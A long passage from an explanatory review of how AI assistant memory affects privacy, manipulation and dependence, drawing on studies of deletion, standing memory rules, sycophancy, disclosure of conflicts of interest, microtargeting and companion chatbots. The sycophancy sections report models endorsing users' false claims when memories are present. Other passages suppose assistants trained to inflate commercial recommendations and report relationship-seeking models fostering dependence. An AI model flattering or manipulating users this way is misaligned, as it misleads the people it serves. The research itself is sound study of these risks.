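Summaries cause a different problem because they mix facts from many conversations. A line saying that the user prefers working from home and plain food may be based on a bowel disease it doesn't mention, so a search for the disease would not find that line. The company can deal with this by rebuilding the summary from the chats that remain after a deletion, but until then the assistant keeps using the old conclusions.

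Deleting a memory does not undo training if the company has already used the conversation to train a model. Jarin and colleagues quote draft guidance in which Britain's data protection regulator accepts that erasing someone's data from a model may require retraining or deleting the model. Few companies would retrain a model for one person, so a user who wants to keep her illness out of a model has to opt out of training beforehand.

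OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. The assistant never consults these logs, so they should not affect its answers, but the company can still hold a fact after the user has deleted it. Some people care only that the assistant has stopped using the fact, while others are troubled that the record exists.

Courts can make a company keep deleted chats for longer than either the user or the company wants. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers had brought against it. The order covered conversations that ordinary ChatGPT users had chosen to delete. OpenAI fought the order, and its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended that September, but the logs it had already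 set aside remained available for the case.

The order required OpenAI to preserve logs for lawyers, but not to use them to personalise answers. Still, people who had confided in ChatGPT believing they could erase the conversation were wrong, and reading the settings carefully would not have warned them. At most, a company can honestly promise to delete chats unless the law requires it to keep them, and OpenAI's page on chat retention now makes deletion subject to its "legal obligations".

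### Rules about what never to remember

If removing a fact is so unreliable, it makes sense to stop the assistant from remembering it at all. In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) designed FENCE, a system that does this with standing rules. The user decides once which kinds of information the assistant must not remember, and FENCE applies that decision to every later conversation.

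The researchers first asked 146 people about times when they had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. From 179 such incidents, they drew up 15 categories of information. These include health, finances and religious or political beliefs. They also include negative self-image, emotionally vulnerable disclosures and conflicts with friends or colleagues, which privacy law does not usually single out. Some categories separate subjects that a simple filter would treat as one. For example, a user may be happy for an assistant to know that she works in technology but not that she is looking for another job while still employed.

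Many of these people could not have protected themselves by withholding details, because the advice they needed about a relationship, a legal problem or their sexual health depended on those details. Others had written while distressed, drunk or half asleep. A temporary chat would have helped only if they had thought of it before they started typing.

FENCE protects all 15 categories by default, but users can deselect some. A small language model on the user's computer checks whether each message falls into a protected category. If one does, the assistant can still use the information in its reply, but the whole conversation stays out of memory and is deleted after 24 hours. A banner shows the category and lets the user keep the chat or allow it into memory. With health protected, the assistant could have written the woman's email without ever bringing up her illness again.

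The system depends on the model recognising what belongs in each category. Xu and colleagues tested four models on 1,300 messages, using the majority view of three researchers as the right answer. Qwen3.5-9B, the model used in FENCE, found 82% of the labels the researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it assigned were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which runs on Google's servers, found 94%, but a slightly smaller share of its labels were correct. The proportion of incorrect labels would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the test contained far more sensitive messages than most people write. All four models did much worse on messages that had divided the researchers, such as one about a severe injury at work, so the categories themselves are part of the difficulty.

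A false alarm loses the user some personalisation, whereas a miss lets the assistant remember what she wanted to keep out. It is therefore reasonable to err towards protection. But FENCE excludes whole conversations, and one participant pointed out that a single chat can run for months and cover many subjects. The same participant gave the example of a fiction writer who might want the assistant to remember a character's traumatic past, which the model could correctly identify as sensitive.

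Fifteen people who had previously wanted an AI to forget something tried FENCE and a version with only the usual memory controls. Their task was to deal with information they did not want kept. With the usual controls, only three found the memory page by themselves, while seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget the information and two deleted the conversation. This was a small test of a prototype, but the results fit the interviews by Taheri and colleagues, in which a participant called the settings of existing assistants "quite buried".

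With the standing rules, 12 of the 15 participants found the memory easier to understand, and the median trust score rose from 3 to 4. Mental effort fell, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Xu and colleagues measured how protected people felt during an hour-long session with a fictional problem. A banner saying that a conversation was "kept out of the AI's memory" would have been just as reassuring if the software behind it had failed. Some participants realized this and wanted to open a new chat to ask what the assistant knew, although the audit suggests that it would prove little if the assistant denied knowing something once.

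Standing rules of this kind also don't affect the company's own copies. Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude training, internal access and security breaches from their scope. Their prototype sent conversations to Google's Gemini service for a reply, so deleting a chat from the prototype's database did not delete whatever Google kept. A court order like the one in the New York Times case would cover such logs even if the conversation had never entered memory.

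A rule about what an assistant stores also can't limit how it uses what it has stored. The woman may want her illness to affect the shopping list but not the message to her landlord. If she excludes health information, she loses the help with food, and if she doesn't, her illness may again affect the message. The participant who told Taheri and colleagues that relevance can't be defined in advance had run into a similar difficulty. Standing exclusions suit facts that a person never wants to hear about again, but they do little for facts that she wants remembered in some settings and not in others.

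Dash and colleagues built a tool, Attribution Shield, that requires even less from the company. It rewrites a message before the user sends it, so that the message no longer reveals anything about her. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about how to quit. In a test on 36 messages, human judges found that the rewritten versions got answers as useful as the originals did in about nine out of ten cases. A fact that never leaves the user's computer cannot end up in a summary, a log or a court file. The method works best when the answer doesn't depend on the removed fact. For example, an assistant can't choose suitable food for someone with a bowel disease if it doesn't know about the disease.

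## Whether knowing about memory protects users from manipulation

Many users will leave personal facts in memory because the assistant needs them to be useful. How safe this is depends partly on whether knowing what is stored helps users judge the answers it affects.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of engaging it. An assistant could use the same memory entry about the woman with the bowel disease to engage her judgment, by telling her that one job allows home working and might suit her, or to exploit it, by playing on her fear of another absence to sell her a supplement.

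To protect herself, she would need to know that the fact is stored, notice when it affects an answer, and know whose interest the answer serves. A settings page can show her only that the fact is stored, and Jarin and colleagues found in their audit that it often omits even that. It can't show her that her illness swayed the assistant's comparison of two jobs last Tuesday, or whether anyone profits if she follows the advice. ChatGPT's list of memory sources could help her notice the influence, but it doesn't show how the answer would have differed without those sources.

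### How memory changes answers

The best-documented effect is that memory makes assistants more agreeable. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured it using the conversations of 38 American college students, who sent a chatbot an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. The researchers asked five models for personal advice, with and without a student's history. They adapted an earlier test based on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Another model judged whether each reply suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

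Adding a memory profile, a short digest of what the student had said, increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout, although giving Llama the conversations themselves increased its agreement by 25%. Memory also affected explanations of politics, but only when the model could work out the student's views. In those cases, students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own outlook on a four-point scale.

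A reply that finds no fault with the user is sometimes correct, so more agreement is not always worse. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta therefore counted only agreement that the facts did not support. They wrote 3,298 messages in the voices of invented users, each containing a claim they had labelled in advance as false, disputed or impossible to verify. They counted a reply as inappropriate agreement if it endorsed or failed to challenge a claim that called for correction.

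Placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The rate rose for every model, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text itself was not the cause. The increase was about as large for high-stakes claims as for medium-stakes ones.

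These figures don't show how often real users get such answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues designed the messages to invite agreement and call this part of the work a stress test. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the question, and an ordinary user's memory may hold little that is relevant to her question.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest failure rates. The researchers gave 18 models a set of memories about a user and a question that called for a neutral answer. On the 200 questions about sycophancy, the median failure rate was 97.8%, and even the best model, GPT-5.2, failed on 59%. But the researchers had searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. They also ran each question three times and counted a single bad answer as a failure. They think these cases approximate the risk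 in real use, which is hard to accept given how they chose them. The test does show that nearly every model has the weakness. Failures fell substantially when the researchers removed the memories, so the memories contributed to them.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried giving the models only the memories that closely resembled the question. With the strictest filter, sycophancy failures fell from 88% to 14%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories 97% of the time, up from 20%. A carefully written instruction never to treat the user's opinions as facts gave a better balance between the two kinds of failure.

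### What gets lost when a conversation becomes a memory

Some of the sycophancy comes from the way memory systems shorten conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated chats in which a user expressed a mistaken belief. They then asked a model a related question, giving it either the full chat or only the snippets that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted. For questions the model had answered correctly with no history, they counted how often it switched to the user's wrong answer.

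| What GPT-5.2 received | Switched on moral questions | Switched on science and medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full chat | 5.7% | 1.1% |
| Snippets from Zep | 18.1% | 3.7% |
| Snippets from MemOS | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Snippets from Mem0 | 41.2% | 3.5% |

The snippets tended to keep what the user had said and drop the assistant's objections. With Mem0, whether the assistant had challenged the mistake made almost no difference. But when the simulated user admitted the mistake, the rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Replacing Mem0's snippets with a prose summary of both sides of the conversation cut it from 41.0% to 12.8%. Bensal and colleagues conclude that the problem comes from how current systems extract memories and is not inherent to remembering people. They tested tools sold to developers, so the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude may behave differently.

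This kind of distortion is hard for a user to catch even if she reads every entry. Suppose the woman told the assistant that her manager was looking for an excuse to dismiss her, and it replied that two absences were weak evidence of this. The assistant might record only that she fears dismissal. She would recognise the fear as her own and have no reason to delete the entry, which could bias the assistant's advice when she asks whether to resign.

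A saved note may also sound more certain than the user did. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that write their own notes and reuse them in later sessions. In one example, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and asks for a method of keeping everything. In a new chat, the user asks for a decluttering guide for a client, and the assistant tells the client to catalogue every item. Across 1,600 tasks and 16 models, later answers relied on the user's claim 68.1% of the time if the assistant had saved it, compared with 35.6% if it had not. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user had given it.

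Some of the difference may arise because the assistants saved claims they were already inclined to accept. But when the researchers firmly instructed one model not to save claims, its failure rate fell to that of runs with no saved note, so the notes themselves probably matter. Newer models did much better. GPT-6-Sol failed in about 15% of runs or fewer, depending on the software around it, compared with 53% to 71% for GPT-5.5. Editing the stored note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation, but it reduced failures only from about 37% to 31%.

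Flattery can count as manipulation even if nobody intended to mislead the user, because it can still exploit her wish for approval. It is also hard to guard against, because people have little reason to check an answer that pleases them. One good defence for a user who knows about memory is to ask the same question in a temporary chat, which leaves her memories out, and compare the answers. This takes a minute, but she will only do it if she already suspects the first answer. These experiments measured models' replies, not how well people correct for the effect once they know about it.

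### When an adviser discloses a conflict of interest

People might be more suspicious if they knew the company gained from an answer. Suppose the assistant remembers the woman's illness and recommends a brand of easily digested meals, and the company behind the assistant earns a commission on each sale. Knowing about the memory would not alert her to the commission.

Some assistants are run by companies that make much of their money from advertising, including Meta and Google. Jain and colleagues note that the Meta AI app tailors its replies using activity on Facebook and Instagram, and that Gemini can draw on a person's web searches. This gives users a reason to ask whether advertisers influence the answers, though it doesn't show that they do. In Microsoft's new Copilot app, the switch for personalised advertising is separate from the one for saved memories, so turning off one does not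 necessarily turn off the other.

The obvious remedy is to disclose the conflict of interest and let people discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can leave them worse off. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details of the experiment, in which 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University played one of two roles:

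1. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely. Advisers also knew that every jar held between $10 and $30.
2. The adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator, who would have to guess what the jar was worth.
3. The estimator read the suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and made a guess. The closer the guess, the more the estimator earned.
4. In one group, advisers also earned more for accurate guesses. In the other two groups, they earned more if the estimator guessed too high.
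5. In one of the groups with this conflict of interest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser earned money. In the other, the estimator learned nothing about it.

Everyone repeated this for six jars, whose average value was $18.16.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
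| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more. Their suggestions exceeded their private estimates by about $3 when the conflict was hidden and by about $7 when the estimator knew of it. Estimators moved further from the advice after a disclosure, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration.

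One flaw in the experiment, which Cain acknowledges, is that people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, so inflated advice sometimes brought their guesses closer to the truth. The average guess after disclosure was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off. The drop in estimators' earnings also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

A second experiment avoided these problems by having 261 people estimate the sale prices of Pittsburgh houses, with the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with nothing to gain from a high guess suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to disclose it suggested $255,000. This time the estimators discounted the advice significantly, which made them more accurate. Yet they still earned less when they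 knew about the conflict, according to *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011).

The researchers suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Some may inflate their advice because they expect the other person to discount it, though a follow-up study found that a smaller group held back instead. The evidence is stronger for the second reason, which the researchers call moral licensing. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had been warned.

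Disclosure can also put pressure on people receiving advice. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, people chose between two rolls of a die for prizes, one worth more than twice as much as the other on average. Some advisers gained only if the person chose the worse roll. When they recommended it without disclosing their interest, 52% of people followed the advice. With disclosure, 81% did. Disclosure made people trust the advice less, but they felt uncomfortable rejecting it, partly because a refusal would imply the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could choose in private or had time to think.

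Much of that pressure probably disappears with an AI assistant, since few people worry about insulting software. A model also has no guilt that a disclosure could relieve, but its designers do, and they might permit themselves more once users "have been warned". Even without feelings, an assistant could learn to exaggerate. If a company trained it to increase sales, and a disclosure made its recommendations less effective, training would favour stronger recommendations.

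The failure to discount advice enough is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the person receiving the advice. Cain describes a test in which 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some were warned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. Their answers still shifted toward the suggested figures, and the warnings had no significant effect.

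### A second opinion, and the argument over realism

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, found that showing people biased and unbiased advice together was one remedy. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, it worked only if people saw both pieces of advice at once, knew which adviser had a conflict of interest, and could see clearly that the conflicted advice was biased.

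An assistant could easily imitate this by producing one answer with memory and another without it. The woman could then see that her illness had changed which job came first. The comparison would be less useful when memory biased the answer only a little, because a slightly flattering answer looks much like a considerate one. It would also do nothing about commercial bias, since both answers would come from the same company.

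Other researchers have found that disclosure does work under more realistic conditions. Koch and Schmidt reported less biased advice when recipients got feedback and advisers had reputations to protect. Church and Kuang reported the same when recipients could punish bad advice, as did Sah when professional norms put clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to identify. Advisers often knew the narrow range that contained the right answer and gave advice outside it, so they must have been lying. A doctor with a financial interest in a drug can usually believe, or at least plausibly claim, that it suits the patient.

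Cain is defending his own results here, but his point is a good one, and Church and Kuang themselves acknowledged that real advisers are harder to catch. But six rounds of guessing the value of coins cannot show what people might learn over months with the same adviser. Feedback in the last three rounds did not help the estimators, though Cain cautions against reading much into so few rounds.

For an AI assistant, the answer probably depends on whether the user can find out that its advice was bad. If the meals it recommends make the woman ill, she will know within a day and can be more suspicious of the next recommendation. If it steers her towards the wrong job, she may never know, because she cannot see how the other job would have turned out.

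### Warnings about targeted messages

A warning attached to a particular message should be more useful than a general statement that a company personalises content. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested such warnings on political advertisements. Microtargeting means tailoring messages to the characteristics of individuals or small groups. The researchers recruited British participants who scored either high or low on one personality trait, openness to experience, and chose their advertisements according to that trait.

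Each participant rated the persuasiveness of 15 real Facebook advertisements on a five-point scale. The researchers showed the advertisements without images or the advertisers' names. Ten suited the participant's personality and five did not. Five of the suitable ones came with a pop-up that the participant had to close. In the later studies, this pop-up described the advertisement as "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

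| Study | Participants | Advantage of advertisements that suited the person | Reduction with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 666 | 0.215 points | 0.026 points |
| 2a | 432 | 0.149 points | 0.033 points |
| 2b | 669 | 0.171 points | 0.063 points |

The reduction was statistically significant only in the last study, which used people who hadn't taken part in the researchers' earlier experiments. Carrella and colleagues describe the warning's effect as practically equivalent to zero in all three studies, but they treated any change smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, which is most of the 0.149-point advantage in Study 2a. In Study 2b, the warning removed more than a third of the advantage. The results are good evidence that a warning doesn't cancel the effect of targeting, but much weaker evidence that it has no effect.

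The ratings are also an imperfect measure of influence. One item asked whether participants liked the advertisement, and a person who has just learned that an advertisement suits her personality may reasonably agree that it does. She might still decide not to click on or share it, but the studies did not test this. Participants also knew that the targeting relied on answers they had given in earlier surveys. In the experiments on explaining advertisements, people seemed to mind this less than tracking across other websites, so little in the warning would have put them off.

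An assistant's memory is similar in this respect, because users supply most of the facts themselves. A label saying that an answer draws on information about a user's illness might therefore reassure her. To put her on guard, the label would probably have to explain what the company wanted from her as well as what it knew.

### How much personal information adds to persuasion

A weak warning matters less if targeting has little effect. In the largest test so far, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on political issues. They gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, sometimes with details such as age and party, and trained others on such information. On average, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points,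 and no method added more than one point.

Other techniques mattered much more. Telling a model to fill the conversation with facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to find a far larger effect. In the study, 900 people debated political and social questions against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant would move towards its side were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who didn't have them.

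But that comparison changes both the opponent and the personal information. A better test compares GPT-4 with and without the facts. The original paper reported a significant advantage for the personalised version, but Salvi and colleagues withdrew that finding in their *Author Correction* (2026) after discovering a calculation error. Their best estimate is still that the facts raised the odds by 48.7%, but the plausible range runs from slightly reducing the odds to more than doubling them. With only 150 debates in each of these groups, the experiment could not distinguish a large benefit from none.

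Results for written messages are also mixed. Carrella and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024) among studies in which messages that ChatGPT tailored to people, even from a single short prompt, consistently outperformed untailored ones. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found small but consistent advantages for advertisements that suited people's personalities. They estimate that better matching could persuade about 2,500 more people per 100,000, enough to matter in a close election. But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, found no advantage when GPT-4 tailored messages to people's attributes. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree that this result does not rule out an advantage, because they tested only one model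 and one way of prompting it.

The studies' results differ partly because Simchon and colleagues asked people how persuasive an advertisement seemed, whereas the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people's opinions had changed. A message can feel well suited to a reader without changing their opinion.

The studies also use different comparisons. Carrella and colleagues compared advertisements matched to a person's personality with ones matched to the opposite personality. Mismatched advertisements may do worse than generic ones, so this comparison may exaggerate the effect of targeting. Hackenburg and colleagues compared personalised conversations with ones that were already persuasive without personal information, which left less room for improvement.

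In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, Stafford reanalysed data from a study of personality targeting and found that the differences between individual advertisements were much larger than the effect of personalisation. He doubts that such small effects count as manipulation. But a small influence can still be manipulative if it works by exploiting someone. He is right, though, that a campaign would usually gain more from finding a better message than from tailoring a mediocre one.

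On present evidence, fears that assistants will use memory to talk people into new political opinions are probably exaggerated. Memory seems more likely to make an assistant endorse what a user already thinks. But none of these persuasion experiments gave a model months of private conversations, and most concerned politics, on which many people have firm views. Knowing that someone is ill and afraid of losing her job might be much more useful for selling her something than knowing her age and party is for changing her vote.

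Turning off memory would also leave most of a model's persuasive power intact. In the last of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, frontier models shifted opinions by about 9 to 12 points on average, and very little of that shift depended on information about the participants. A user who turns off memory and then becomes less careful may overlook the more common danger of confident arguments that contain many factual claims, some of them wrong.

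## Whether knowing about memory protects users from dependence

Dependence builds up over many conversations, whereas a manipulative answer can do harm in one. This gradual buildup complicates consent because people agree to memory, if they agree at all, before they have any history with the assistant, and that history may change what they want.

Suppose the woman with the bowel disease turns memory on in January so that she no longer has to explain her diet. By June she spends most evenings telling the assistant about her illness and her fears for her job. If she then sees a pop-up about whether to keep memory on, she will sincerely choose to keep it, though in January she might have thought those evenings a sad way to live. It is hard to say which permission should count, since she gave the first only for help with shopping and months of conversation had changed her by the time she gave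 the second.

People use "dependence" to mean emotional attachment, reliance on advice, or lock-in. A user is emotionally attached if she would miss the assistant if it disappeared. She relies on its advice if, for example, she consults it before every decision. She is locked in if she would lose something by switching to another assistant or to none. These can occur separately. An accountant can rely on an assistant all day without caring about it, and someone who dislikes a product may stay because teaching a new one the same facts would take weeks. Each becomes harmful only when it weakens a person's own abilities, other relationships or freedom to leave.

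### How quickly a preference can change

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or another participant. The study then randomly assigned each person to one of the two for a five-minute text conversation. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The type of partner affected this choice even among people who had originally asked for a human.

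Shi and colleagues emphasise AI's appeal, but their group sizes suggest that most of this gap came from the human conversations. About 68% of the people who talked to an AI for five minutes had asked for one, so that group's preference for AI hardly rose. Among those who talked to a sympathetic stranger for the same time, about 62% had asked for an AI, and the share who preferred one fell to 45.5% afterwards.

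A changed preference can also be better informed. People who had wanted a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected, which is a good reason to reconsider. The worry about dependence applies when someone comes to want the assistant more without getting more out of it. Five minutes is too short to distinguish the two cases.

### Five days with and without memory

The most direct test of memory comes from Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells an assistant with memory. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask an AI model for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. The researchers set each day's topic, such as personal boundaries or ways of showing affection.

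Everyone first completed a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three assistants:

- An assistant with no memory, which started afresh every day.
- An assistant with conversation memory, which received a growing summary of the person's earlier sessions.
- An assistant with a survey profile, which received a description that Gemini had written from the questionnaire.

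People felt closer to the assistant after each session, but memory made no clear difference to this. The researchers also tested reliance by asking participants for unusual uses of a household object while the AI offered suggestions, some of which were impossible. Participants believed that plausible answers would affect their bonus. Those whose assistant had memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than those whose assistant lacked it.

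The table compares each kind of personalisation against no memory. Cohen's d expresses a difference relative to the ordinary variation in people's answers, and researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Conversation memory | Survey profile | Main planned test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, averaged over five days | No clear difference (d = 0.03) | No clear difference (d = 0.08) | Yes |
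| Impossible suggestions accepted | No clear difference (d = 0.05) | No clear difference (d = 0.07) | Yes |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | More (d = 0.17) | No clear difference (d = 0.10) | No, exploratory |
| Personal disclosures counted in messages | Faster rise per session (d = 0.08) | No clear difference | No, exploratory |
| Agreement that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | Lower (d = −0.23) | Lower (d = −0.16) | No, exploratory |

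The exploratory results are weak evidence because Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons, and with so many measures a few differences will appear by chance. Accepting more of the plausible suggestions may not be a bad thing, since these were the ones worth accepting. Participants whose assistant had memory seem to have trusted it slightly more without losing their ability to spot nonsense, although a bad suggestion about a marriage is harder to spot than an impossible use for a household object.

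The result on disclosure matters more for awareness. By the researchers' count, personal disclosures rose faster from day to day among people whose assistant remembered their conversations, yet these people did not report deeper or more intimate conversations than other participants. A user could therefore know that an assistant remembers her and still not notice that she is telling it more. But the averages were close (3.3 disclosures compared with 3.0), and the extra disclosures may have been trivial.

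Comfort with human advice fell among people whose assistant had no memory and among those whose assistant remembered past conversations, but not among those whose assistant used a survey profile. The difference between the survey and no-memory groups was statistically clear for advice from experts and borderline for advice from friends. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that an assistant working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine, whereas one that remembers past conversations seems more like a person and replaces people more easily. This does not easily explain why comfort also fell in the no-memory group. The trial also had no group that went without AI, so it cannot show that talking to AI caused the fall.

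The trial could have missed a modest effect on closeness, because its margin of error allows for closeness growing about 50% faster with memory than without it. The researchers also saw the model heightening the emotion in some pilot conversations, so they told every version not to do this. A company that wants people to keep talking might not take that sensible precaution.

On the first day, before the assistant had anything to remember, people in the memory group were less inclined to take its advice than people in the group without memory. The researchers think this may be because the memory group's assistant had extra instructions about personalising replies. If so, those instructions may have affected later results as well.

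Participants noticed the personalisation. Both personalised groups gave much higher ratings for how well the assistant knew them and tailored its answers (d = 0.67 for conversation memory and 0.79 for the survey profile). However, participants learned which version they had used only after the study. The researchers varied the assistant's memory but not what they told participants about it, so the trial cannot show whether telling people about memory protects them from dependence. To test that, the researchers would have had to explain the memory and its possible effects to a random half of the people who had it, then compare the two halves.

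### Friendliness compared with memory

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial in which memory was a secondary question. The main question was what happens when a model is "relationship-seeking", meaning that it jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences of its own and behaves as if invested in the user.

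The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that made the model warmer when added to its internal activity as it processed text, and colder when subtracted. They used it to create five versions, from very distant to very friendly. Users could not easily undo the vector's effect by asking the model to behave differently.

The trial enrolled 2,028 British adults, who talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. A random draw determined how friendly the model was, whether participants discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model received summaries of their earlier conversations.

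On 100-point scales, people who talked with relationship-seeking models felt about ten points better understood than people who talked with colder models, and about six points sadder when each week's conversations ended. The relationship-seeking models were 11 points more engaging in the first session but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Feelings of being understood also declined over the month.

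Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the assistant while liking it less. They treat this as a possible sign of dependency, because people seemed to want something they enjoyed less. They estimate one additional case of this pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a colder one. However, they measured wanting with a single question about sadness, and reported sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Participants were also losing a paid activity, though pay cannot explain why those with relationship-seeking models were sadder.

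Memory had much less effect than relationship-seeking. It did not make the model more engaging, likeable or helpful, and it did not change participants' emotional or social health. It moved their view of the assistant from "tool" towards "friend" by about three points, compared with about 14 for relationship-seeking. It also raised their ratings of how conscious AI in general seemed by about 4.5 points, compared with about 11. Kirk and colleagues add that memory improved some signs of a good relationship, but most of its effects were null.

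People could tell whether the model had memory, but not perfectly. When asked whether it seemed to remember earlier conversations, people whose model had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, and people whose model had none gave 33.0. Among those without memory, relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13.2 points more personalised. Users apparently judge how well an assistant knows them partly by its manner, so a warm assistant may still seem to know them with memory switched off.

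Friendliness is also harder to switch off than memory, because companies build much of it into the model. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. On this measure, the median 2025 model was a little over halfway from the unmodified model in their trial to the version that produced the most attachment.

### The four-week ChatGPT trial

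A trial by MIT and OpenAI was similar in length but did not vary memory. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 981 American adults who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice).

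People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers controlled for their starting levels. But nobody was randomly assigned to heavy use, so people might have talked to ChatGPT more because their month was going badly. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week.

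Shi and colleagues also report whom the same 981 people would choose to talk to about personal matters. Over the month, the share willing to choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share willing to choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Willingness to choose AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among those assigned personal topics and hardly changed among those assigned impersonal ones.

Yet Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were slightly less emotionally dependent than those who chose their own, after accounting for time spent. So people can come to prefer an AI for personal conversations without becoming distressed when they can't use it. A company that looked only for distress would miss this change, but it would also be wrong to treat every such preference as a sign of illness.

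### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

Some laws on companion chatbots require regular reminders that the user is not talking to a person, which most adults already know. In the five-minute experiments, Shi and colleagues told everyone beforehand whether their partner was an AI or a human, and people's preferences still changed. The experiments show that knowing this does not prevent the change, but they cannot measure what a reminder adds because they did not compare people who received reminders with people who did not.

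Knowing that a companion is artificial does not prevent attachment either. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which compares people's relationships with Replika and ChatGPT, describes Replika users who knew that the chatbot was a construction but were unsure what kind of thing it was. Most of them still reported emotional connections at least as strong as those with people, although their knowledge made them less willing to credit the chatbot with deeper human qualities.

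Shi and colleagues cite several other experiments in which people found a message less empathetic and less satisfying when it was labeled as AI-written. A reminder that the assistant is an AI might therefore make a conversation feel less warm for a while. But that effect may fade with repetition, especially for someone who has good reasons to keep talking.

The people a chatbot affects most may also be the least receptive to a written notice about it. In Guingrich and Graziano (2025), *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 183 adults either chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day over three weeks. Those in the chatbot group who most wanted company or support tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with other people. This is a correlation, but it suggests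 that some people see a chatbot as humanlike because they need it to be, and a written notice will not change that.

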